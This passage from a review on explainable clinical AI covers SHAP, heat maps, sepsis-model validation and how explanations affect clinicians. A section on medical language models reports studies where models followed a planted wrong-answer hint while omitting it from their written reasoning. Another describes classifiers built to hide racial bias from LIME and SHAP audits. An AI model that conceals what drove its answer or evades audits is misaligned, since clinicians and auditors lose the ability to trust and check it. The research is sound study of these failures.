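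Their criticism also applies only to post hoc explanations, not to models that people can read directly. Babic and colleagues accept that limiting developers to simpler models does little harm where complex ones perform no better, as can happen with well-structured patient records. For a sepsis score based on laboratory results and vital signs, they and Rudin could therefore both advise a hospital to use the readable model if it is as accurate as the complex one, and to test whichever model it chooses on patients.

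## The case for telling clinicians what a model can and cannot do

Some researchers think clinicians need to know how a model performed in testing, preferably before they get their first alert from it. A doctor who doesn't know where a model performs poorly has little idea when to overrule it, yet a hospital can test a sepsis model on thousands of patients without telling the doctor on the surgical ward the results. These researchers agree with supporters of testing that trust in a model should depend on its record, but they don't think it's enough for the hospital or the regulator to know that record.

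### What pathologists asked about a new assistant

Much of this view comes from *Hello AI*, a study at Google by Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019). They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know far more than the reasons for individual results. They compared the program to a colleague they might ask for a second opinion. Pathologists usually know whether such a colleague tends to grade cancers severely and how well the colleague's standards match their own, and they wanted to know the same about the software before working with it.

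Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sort these requests into four kinds:

- Capabilities and limitations: how accurate the assistant is overall, and on the kinds of tissue that pathologists themselves find difficult.
- Functionality: what information it uses, for instance whether it has the patient's history.
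- Medical point of view: who supplied the diagnoses it learned from, and whether it leans towards grading cancers as more or less severe.
- Design objective: what the developers optimised, such as missing few cancers or raising few false alarms.

A feature attribution would help only with functionality, because a doctor who reads the list of inputs may notice that one is missing. The interviews covered 21 people and one tool, so they can't show how common these requests are among doctors. The researchers also worked for the company developing the tool. But the pathologists were looking at real predictions, not just giving opinions about AI in general.

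The team then tried to answer the requests, but standard performance figures did not help much. Pathologists who saw the assistant's positive predictive value and sensitivity did not know what to do with them, partly because they had no such figures for themselves. A pathologist inclined to put a cancer in grade group 2 wants to know how often that grade is too high when she chooses it and how often it is too high when the assistant does, and an overall accuracy figure does not show either.

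The developers had compared the model with general pathologists, and one of its clearest advantages was distinguishing grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2. They therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the assistant's answer carefully if it was group 1. In feedback after a trial with 20 pathologists, participants named this advice as the most useful part of the introduction, although only nine of the 17 who responded mentioned it.

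Other requests were harder to meet. Pathologists wanted to know how well the model did on crushed tissue, but the experts who labelled the images had recorded the cancer grade and not whether the tissue was crushed. The team could not calculate the answer until it paid for new labels, which it did mainly because the model had stopped improving. The team also had to ask several people about the model's odd mistakes, such as marking one half of a gland as cancer and the other half as healthy, because no single engineer knew them all. Developers can therefore fail to report a model's limits because they have never measured them.

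### Intensive care, rehabilitation and radiology

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. Each clinician imagined a prediction that contradicted their impression, such as an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had not worried them. All ten wanted to see the clinically relevant features behind the prediction. They also wanted to know where the model might fall short, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it did worse.

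Figures such as sensitivity mattered to these clinicians when they first decided whether to use a tool. After that, they expected to judge it by how often it was right about their own patients, which is a weak test. If 12% of a model's alerts are correct, there is a 28% chance that a doctor's first ten alerts are all false, and she might give up on the model. If the model misses most cases of sepsis, she may never find out, because she gets no alert for those patients.

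In Singapore, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, showed 12 health professionals and four students a tutorial for software that assesses the movements of stroke patients. It covered the training data, the model's performance and three kinds of local explanation. The researchers wanted to know whether people without technical training could use a standard measure such as the F1 score to decide if the system was good enough. This score combines positive predictive value and sensitivity:

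F1 = 2 × positive predictive value × sensitivity / (positive predictive value + sensitivity)

The invented sepsis model, with a positive predictive value of 25% and a sensitivity of 60%, has an F1 score of about 0.35. A model with those two values swapped has the same score but would miss 75% of cases instead of 40%. A doctor who sees only the F1 score cannot tell which model she has. Lee and colleagues report that participants wanted a benchmark to compare the figure with, a description of the practical benefit, and a chance to try the system out. The participants build trust in new colleagues over time and expected to do the same with software.

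The 11 radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed in Thailand answered from experience, having all used such a system every day for about four years. They considered heat maps and confidence levels the most important things on the screen. They also asked for the software's sensitivity, specificity and known limitations, and how it calculated its confidence. One said she wanted "the range of what it's good and not good at". Another pointed out that a diagnosis of tuberculosis usually requires the patient's history, so software that reads only the image can mislead. The study's ten AI experts put more emphasis on the training data and the model's blind spots than the radiologists did.

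None of these studies made clinicians choose between reasons for single predictions and facts about the model, so we can't tell from the studies which matters more. Most of the clinicians seem to want both. Facts about the model help when clinicians are first introduced to a system and decide how to use it, and reasons for a prediction help when it surprises them.

### What the Geneva workshops ranked first

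In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked people to set priorities. They held six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, each attended by 20 to 29 people. Only 11 of the 31 original panel members were health professionals. The rest included patients, medical students, software developers and administrative staff.

In one workshop, participants sorted possible requirements for AI into essential, useful and accessory. In later workshops, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much of each requirement they would need before accepting AI in five situations, ranging from a public chatbot to a treatment recommendation.

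| Requirement | Share who called it essential | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of a decision | 84% | 8.2 |
| The model's confidence | 68% | 8.7 |
| Factors behind a decision | 68% | 8.6 |
| Documentation of training data | 68% | 7.6 |
| Concrete examples and limits | 32% | 8.1 |
| Reports on performance and bias | 32% | 8.1 |
| How the model works in general | 24% | 7.1 |

Human review came first in the sorting, but it is a safeguard rather than information about a model or a prediction. Among the remaining items, twice as many participants called the factors behind a decision essential as called performance reports essential, which counts against the idea that people want facts about performance above all. The gap nearly disappears in the ratings, perhaps because of the wording. Participants sorted the cards with AI in general in mind but gave the ratings for particular uses.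 Bjelogrlic and colleagues do not report the health professionals' answers separately, so clinicians may have ranked things differently from the other participants.

The panel gave the ratings twice, before and after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do. Average requirements for the five situations changed by at most 0.25 points, while individual answers typically varied by two to four points around the average. The briefing therefore made little difference to what this group asked for. However, some people joined the panel between the two ratings, and a longer course might have had more effect.

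### The same bars at two hospitals

Clinicians cannot learn from a feature attribution how often a model is right. The SHAP calculation uses the model, the patient's inputs and the reference patients' inputs, but no information about who later developed sepsis. Developers trained the model on outcomes, but only those of patients in the training data, who may have been treated elsewhere.

Suppose two hospitals run the same sepsis model with the same reference patients, and the man from the surgical ward could be in either. Both programs display 40% for him and the same bars, which add up to the 30-point difference between his score and the average of 10%.

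Each hospital then follows 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40%.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 40% | 40% |
| Lactate | +15 | +15 |
| Heart rate | +10 | +10 |
| Recent operation | +8 | +8 |
| Blood pressure | −3 | −3 |
| Developed sepsis, of 100 patients | 40 | 15 |

The model is well calibrated at the first hospital but greatly overestimates the risk at the second, perhaps because many patients there have liver disease, which can raise lactate without an infection. If doctors gave antibiotics to all 100 patients at each hospital, 60 would receive them unnecessarily at the first and 85 at the second. The difference is too large to be due to chance, as the 95% confidence intervals for the share of patients who need antibiotics are about 31% to 50% at the first hospital and 9% to 23% at the second.

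The second hospital could use its own patients as the reference group. This would change the bars, but they would still contain no information about outcomes. Heat maps, Anchors rules and counterfactuals also lack this information, because the methods that produce them use only the model and its inputs. A model's confidence level doesn't provide it either, because in this example the confidence level is the 40% itself, which is wrong.

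Case-based systems are a partial exception because they can show what happened to similar patients. But five cases are too few to tell these two hospitals apart. Even at the second, a doctor would have about a 16% chance of seeing two or more patients with sepsis among the five. The cases also have to come from her own hospital. A system could give her a good estimate by showing how many of the last 100 local patients with a score near 40% had sepsis, but this would be a calibration check displayed beside one patient's score.

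### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Something similar happened with the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the published figures give this table:

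| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, the figure Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts identified patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

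Much of the dispute about these figures concerned what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that each definition of sepsis produces a different model. They propose seven questions for clinicians to ask before trusting an AI tool, including how the developers defined the outcome, whether they studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong. None of the questions is about the reasons behind a single prediction.

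Epic's sepsis model was not opaque in the way a neural network is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with fixed weights, so Epic could have calculated each input's contribution exactly, without post hoc approximation. Even with a perfectly faithful explanation of every score, a doctor at Michigan might not have known that about seven in eight alerts were false. She could have learned this from one sentence giving the local figures.

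The figures had to be local, because a hospital that relied on an average could have badly misjudged how well the Epic sepsis model worked for its own patients. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined several of these tests and found an average AUC of 0.65, with far larger differences between sites than chance would produce.

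Epic released a second version in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version predicts sepsis as an international consensus defines it. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. Epic replaced a model that people could read with one that is much harder to read, but the newer model seems to rank patients better. In the test at four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues published in 2026, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92.

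Most of its alerts were still false, and results still varied widely between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital that uses the model to validate it locally. Local training makes local validation more important because each hospital now has, in effect, a different model. Product labels and the law require makers to disclose some performance facts, but a maker can't put a hospital's own results on a label before the hospital has produced them.

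### Patterns across many explanations

Supporters of local explanations can reply that one explanation says little about a model's weaknesses, but thousands of them together can say a lot. A developer might average the size of each input's SHAP values over all N patients:

importance of input i = (|φᵢ| for patient 1 + … + |φᵢ| for patient N) / N

If the hour when blood was taken ranked near the top, the developer would have good reason to suspect a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the available data but has little to do with the disease. Perhaps staff at that hospital take blood at night only when they are worried about a patient. The model would then do badly at a hospital that tests everyone at night.

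DeGrave and colleagues did this kind of work on chest X-rays, in the COVID-19 study that Abgrall and colleagues describe. The networks they examined looked accurate on images from the same sources as the training data but did much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps for many patients helped to show that the networks were relying partly on text markers and on the patient's position, which differed between the sources of the images with and without COVID-19. A text marker highlighted in a single image could have been an accident, but the same pattern across many images was evidence of a shortcut.

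Pooled local explanations can add to knowledge of the model as a whole and suggest why it might fail elsewhere, but only a test on patients there, with their outcomes, can show how often it does. A developer who has the outcomes can also apply the Shapley formula to the model's errors instead of its predictions, to see which inputs make the errors larger.

Developers can do this work, and so can hospital data teams and outside researchers if they can run the model on thousands of records. For a commercial product, those teams and researchers may need the maker's cooperation. Measuring accuracy takes less access, because a hospital needs only the stored scores and a record of which patients developed sepsis.

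The doctor on the surgical ward can do neither. If a shortcut affects one patient in 50 and she looks at ten explanations during a shift, she has about an 18% chance of seeing it at least once, and she would probably take it for a quirk. Radiologists see far more cases. Those interviewed in Thailand read about 31 chest X-rays a day and had learned to recheck findings that their software often got wrong. They named nipple shadows and heart monitor leads as recurring false alarms. But they could recognise these mistakes because the answer was visibly wrong. A shortcut that usually gives the right answer at their hospital would not look like a mistake until the hospital bought a new X-ray machine or began to treat different patients.

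## Whether explanations describe the model correctly

A doctor who revises a patient's risk after reading an explanation assumes the explanation matches what the model computed. Supporters of explaining each prediction think the match is close enough to be useful. Rudin thinks a post hoc explanation must be wrong for some patients, so she would use a model people can read instead. Supporters of testing also doubt the match, but they would rather check patients' outcomes. Those who want clinicians to know how often a model fails don't need this assumption, because they count errors directly.

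### Choosing the reference patients

A different reference group can change the sign of a SHAP value as well as its size. Suppose a sepsis model has two inputs:

risk (%) = 10 + 10 × (lactate − 1) + 0.4 × (heart rate − 90)

The man on the surgical ward has a lactate of 3.0 and a heart rate of 115, so his risk is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40%. For a formula this simple, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between his value and the group average.

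| Reference group | Average lactate | Average heart rate | Average risk | SHAP value, lactate | SHAP value, heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ward | 1.0 | 90 | 10% | +20 | +10 |
| Intensive care | 3.5 | 100 | 39% | −5 | +6 |

His lactate looks alarming in the first row and reassuring in the second. Both calculations are correct because his lactate is high for a surgical ward but slightly low for intensive care.

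### Inputs that rise and fall together

Correlated inputs cause a harder problem. Suppose another model receives lactate and breathing rate but uses only lactate, predicting 40% if lactate is raised and 10% if it is not. Of 100 reference patients, 50 have raised lactate, 50 have fast breathing and 40 have both. The average prediction is 25%.

The man has a raised lactate and breathes fast. To calculate his SHAP values, a program must estimate what the model would predict from his breathing rate alone. It can fill in lactate values from all 100 reference patients, or only from the 50 who also breathe fast.

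| | Borrowing from all 100 | Borrowing from the 50 who breathe fast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from breathing rate alone | 25% | 34% |
| SHAP value of lactate | 15 | 10.5 |
| SHAP value of breathing rate | 0 | 4.5 |

The second version gives 4.5 points to an input that has no effect on the model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that it can give a lot of credit to completely irrelevant inputs. The first version avoids that mistake, but it uses the unrealistic records described earlier. It is still the better guide here for a doctor deciding which measurement to repeat, because a new breathing rate would not change the prediction.

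Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited such artificial records to hide bias from both methods. They built classifiers that classified real people purely by race or gender but used a harmless input for records that looked artificial. On two datasets, one about reoffending and one about crime rates, LIME ranked the harmless input first in every test case. SHAP was harder to fool. With one harmless input, it failed to rank race first in 84% of the reoffending cases and all of the crime cases, but with two harmless inputs it failed in only 67% and 71%. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also agreed with the original biased ones on only 75% to 91% of test cases.

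This would happen in a hospital only if the model's maker cheated, which seems unlikely. The result matters more to regulators, because a model may still use race even if race does not rank near the top of its SHAP chart.

### Why a SHAP value doesn't answer "what if?"

If the doctor suspects that salbutamol has raised the man's lactate, she wants to know how the prediction would change if his lactate were lower. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values cannot in general be used to work this out. For example, if lactate were the model's only input, its SHAP value would be the man's prediction minus the average prediction, whether the model's curve was rising, flat or falling at his lactate level. Even a SHAP value of zero wouldn't show that lactate has no effect, because the curve could be rising steeply where it crosses the average.

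The proof extends this to many inputs. For any SHAP value and any behaviour of the prediction near the patient, some sufficiently flexible model has both. Suppose someone uses SHAP values to identify models in which raising the lactate raises the predicted risk. In the worst case, a rule that catches 70% of these models will also wrongly pick at least 70% of the others, which is no better than guessing.

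The theorem covers flexible models such as neural networks, but not simple linear formulas, including logistic regressions like the Epic Deterioration Index. It also concerns the worst case, and real models might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight public datasets, none of them clinical. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods based only on small changes did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

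Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Checking whether 10 pixels of an X-ray watermark affect a prediction could take about 20,000 runs, but replacing a patient's lactate with a normal value takes only one. This supports Babic and colleagues' suggestion that doctors should be able to change the inputs themselves.

### Heat maps from a scrambled network

A heat map should change if the network loses everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps from the Grad-CAM method changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that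 traces outlines in a picture without any training.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. A radiologist would have trouble spotting this failure, because a map that traces the edges of the lungs and heart looks sensible whatever the network has learned.

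*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. It found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified test in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be suitable for some uses. Passing the original test doesn't prove much, because a Grad-CAM map that changes with the weights can still highlight the wrong area. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing as a minimum that even the simplest method should meet.

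### Matching the radiologist or matching the model

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists at locating 10 conditions in chest X-rays. All seven were less accurate than the radiologists, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but it fell furthest short of the radiologists on small findings and complicated shapes. It located disease better when the model's confidence was higher. Results on mammograms are also modest. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, cites a test in which Grad-CAM's most strongly highlighted point was inside the lesion in about 41% of cases.

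These comparisons measure agreement with experts, which is different from faithfulness. If a network detects pneumonia from the letter R at the edge of the film, a faithful heat map colours the letter and scores zero against a radiologist's outline of the pneumonia. A map that coloured the diseased lung would score well but misrepresent the network. A low score can therefore mean that the heat map is wrong or that the network is using the wrong part of the image. Either way, radiologists shouldn't treat the coloured area as an outline of the disease.

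A more direct test of faithfulness is to give the network only the parts of the image that the heat map ranks highest, then add the rest gradually and measure how quickly the prediction recovers. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* did this with chest X-rays. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for areas chosen at random, although its maps looked more focused. The study therefore advises caution with the measure. An X-ray with most of its area missing, like the artificial records in SHAP, is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the resulting prediction may be weak evidence of how the network processes a complete X-ray.

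Another option is to design the network so that it needs no separate heat map. *MedicalPatchNet* scores each patch of an X-ray separately and then combines the scores, so a radiologist can trust a map of the patch scores to show how much each patch contributed. Its average AUC across 14 findings was 0.902, compared with 0.911 for a similar network without this design.

### Attention weights and prototypes

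*Attention Is Not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention weights in networks that classify text, including hospital notes. On most tasks, the weights agreed only weakly with how much the prediction changed when the researchers removed each word. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights for the same text that gave almost the same prediction. If a network gave three hospital visits weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and reversing the weights left the predicted risk unchanged, they would give a doctor no reason to think the first visit mattered most.

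Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real network uses one learned rule to produce the weights for every text. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different weights, the alternatives were harder to find. Those weights were also less useful when transferred to a simpler model. The paper adds that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. On some tasks, though, giving every word the same weight worked about as well, so attention could explain little there. A maker that displays attention maps could test its own product by comparing it with a version that uses equal weights.

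A prototype network uses similarity scores in its calculation, but viewers may be wrong about what makes two patches similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) altered photographs of birds with noise too faint for people to notice, and the network then matched a prototype of a head to a bird's belly. In another experiment, image compression that viewers would hardly notice changed the scores. Differences between X-ray machines might also affect the scores on mammograms.

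### Written reasoning on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models had to quote the part of the question that each step of their reasoning relied on. When the researchers blanked out one quoted part at a time, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because a patient with six typical findings would usually get the same diagnosis with only five.

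In a second, more worrying test, the researchers added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did about half the time. On a ward, the hint might be a line in the notes calling a patient's fever a normal reaction to surgery. A language model could repeat that opinion but cite the patient's blood pressure and temperature as the reasons, so the doctor would think she had independent support for it.

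Researchers disagree about how to interpret such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply which argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Reasoning can leave out one influence and describe the others correctly, but it is of little use to a doctor if the missing influence decided the answer.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited questions to change details that a careful reader should notice, such as altering a patient's age or replacing "reports fever" with "does not report fever". Across 11 openly available models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. One model, asked how to prevent *chronic* mountain sickness, wrote about the acute form. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping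 the same answer was often reasonable. But in about another 17% of cases, the answer changed and the reasoning did not mention the new detail, so a doctor reading it could not have learned why the answer was different.

Xu and colleagues also cut or altered the reasoning and let the models continue, which made almost no difference to accuracy. They call reasoning that does not determine the answer "decorative", and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what does determine the answer. The 72.9% is a poor guide to the strongest current systems, because most of the models were small and by 2026 rather old, and the researchers did not store the reasoning of the three commercial models.

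More capable models do not necessarily give more faithful explanations. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the facts cited in models' explanations with the facts that affected their answers to 30 medical questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored 0.50, and the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. With so few questions, the plausible range for GPT-3.5's score was wide, from 0.18 to 0.77.

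### When two methods disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, and clinicians may not mind. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs set off the hospital's alarm. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw a correct warning with two lists of three contributing factors, each list from a different explanation method.

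For the first patient, one list put the vital sign that later set off the alarm at the top, while the other left it out. For the second patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians were largely unconcerned as long as the warning was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and some pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. One senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

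That is a sensible response to an alert that only prompts someone to look at the patient. Using the list to decide that an alert was false would be riskier, but the study did not test this because every warning was correct. Clinicians also tended to trust explanations that matched their own thinking. One doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Judging explanations this way tests whether they are medically plausible, and it would favour a list that names the right vital sign even if the model had relied on something else.

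### How to test a product

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a framework for testing explanations in medical imaging. They work at the FDA, but the framework is not agency policy. It has four criteria, which they would test in this order:

1. Consistency: whether the explanation stays similar after small changes to the image.
2. Plausibility: whether it agrees with what experts consider relevant.
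3. Fidelity, another word for faithfulness: whether it reflects how the model reached its output.
4. Usefulness: whether it helps clinicians do the task better or faster.

Lago and colleagues tested the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion whose location was known. They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in the network's feature maps, while Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on the prediction. The heat maps changed with the radiation dose and with rotation of the image, even when the network's accuracy remained stable. Ablation-CAM's heat maps matched the lesions better than Eigen-CAM's and had higher fidelity. Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, and they leave it to others to set a passing threshold for each application.

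Because this order tests plausibility before fidelity, a heat map that correctly showed a network's reliance on text markers could fail at the second step. Lago and colleagues give the example of a faithful but implausible map that highlights patient information in the background. Testing fidelity first would avoid discarding explanations that reveal a flawed model.

Small errors in an explanation, such as a chart giving lactate 15 points instead of 18, hardly matter to the doctor on the surgical ward because she will do the same thing. But she could make a harmful decision if the explanation leaves out the input that drove the prediction, credits one that had no effect, or gets the direction of an effect wrong. For example, if the chart attributes a correct alert to a raised lactate that the model barely used, she might dismiss the alert because salbutamol explains the lactate. Heat maps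 that look the same for any network, and reasoning that omits the influence of a colleague's mistaken opinion, are dangerous for the same reason.

No single score can show whether a product's explanations are faithful, because SHAP values and counterfactuals describe different things about a model. The maker should first state what a doctor may conclude from the display. If a sepsis chart is supposed to show which measurements the alert depends on, testers could take several hundred recent patients from the hospital and set the top-ranked input to a normal value for each. They would then rerun the same version of the model and compare the fall in risk with the fall from changing a random input or one not shown on the chart. They should change closely related inputs together to avoid creating impossible patients. For the model above that uses only lactate, a normal value lowers the man's predicted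 risk from 40% to 10%, although lactate's SHAP value is at most 15 points. A chart meant to show the effect of a normal lactate should therefore display 30 points.

Testers could check image software with pairs of synthetic images that differ only in a lesion or a text marker. For a language model, they could add a wrong opinion to the referral letter. They could also train a copy of the model to rely on a known shortcut and check whether the shortcut appears in the explanations. The maker would have to run this last test because it requires retraining the model, but a hospital could run the others if the maker let it submit altered records and images.

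## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Even a faithful explanation helps a patient only if it leads the doctor to a better decision. A doctor might like a SHAP chart and say that it makes her trust the model more, but still order the same antibiotics she would have ordered without it. Studies of clinicians' opinions about explanations therefore need to be considered separately from studies of their decisions, and the findings on opinions are usually more encouraging.

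### Three reviews

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged or used explanations from image-reading AI. The median study had 10 clinicians, and 33 studies (65%) had 10 or fewer. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk, partly because they rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians high-risk, however good its design. Twenty-one studies collected clinicians' opinions without measuring whether their decisions changed.

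Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 (73%) reported that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 (68%) reported an improvement. The figure for decisions is weaker evidence for explanations than it seems, because Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with unexplained AI. If doctors do better with a prediction and a heat map than alone, the study can count as a success for explanation even when the prediction caused all of the improvement.

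*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies from all branches of medicine, leaving out those with fewer than 30 clinicians. Thirteen of the 45 tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), covered only trust and found ten studies.

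| Studies reviewed | Outcome | Number | Better or higher | Mixed | No effect | Worse or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging, any size | Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Imaging, any size | Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All medicine, at least 30 clinicians | Trust and similar attitudes | 10 | 4 | – | 3 | 3 |
| All medicine, at least 30 clinicians | Performance | 13 | 5 | – | 6 | 2 |
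| All medicine, any size, to March 2023 | Trust | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The larger studies are clearly less favourable. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, and researchers may be more likely to publish the favourable ones. But counting studies is a crude way to summarise them, because it gives an experiment with 30 doctors the same weight as one with 300, and "no effect" may only mean that a study was too small to detect one. Jackson and colleagues also used a broad definition of explanation that included anything meant to explain, support or clarify the AI's decision. Only two of the 45 studies they included took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves.

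The evidence on trust is also weak because it consists mostly of ratings. The largest study in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more willing to trust and use them, but both measures were the physicians' own opinions. Another of the ten studies had two participants. Clinicians' ratings of their own understanding are also doubtful. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test in which 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood AI outputs better than they did.

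More trust is not always better. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", which means trusting a system more when it is likely to be right and the doctor is likely to be wrong. If a display raises trust in every prediction, the effect on patients depends on how often the model is right.

### Adding a heat map to a prediction

To measure what an explanation contributes, researchers must compare the same prediction with and without it. The test of Prescience with anaesthetists lacked this comparison, but Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) included it in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons worked alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well, according to Ud Din and colleagues, who rate the study at low risk of bias.

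| What the surgeons had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and heat map | 88.5% |

The prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. The heat map added 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance, and 31% of the changes of mind it prompted were for the worse. If every surgeon graded every scan, there were 875 answers at each stage, so a gain of 0.8 points is 7 answers. The heat map would then have changed about 18 answers, correcting 12 or 13 and making 5 or 6 wrong. On those numbers, the true effect could be anywhere from a very slight loss to a gain of nearly two points. The study is therefore consistent with a small benefit from the heat map, but not with one close to that of the prediction. It is still one of the 23 positive results for decisions in the review.

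The order of the stages may have reduced the heat map's effect. A surgeon who has already answered twice may be reluctant to change again, and surgeons might use the map more if they saw it together with the prediction. Natali, Famiglini and colleagues (2023) used a different design, a crossover test with 16 orthopaedists, and also found no gain in accuracy from adding coloured maps to AI predictions.

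Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) deployed an AI system in an emergency department to detect COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays and display Grad-CAM heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues report that the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. The study tested the prediction and the heat map together, so it can't show that a different explanation would have made the physicians respond. The physicians may also have used the display without changing their diagnoses, for example by ordering another test sooner. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did report better diagnoses in live use at three centres, with software that explains during an ultrasound scan how it grades narrowed neck arteries.

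### When more explanation made clinicians less accurate

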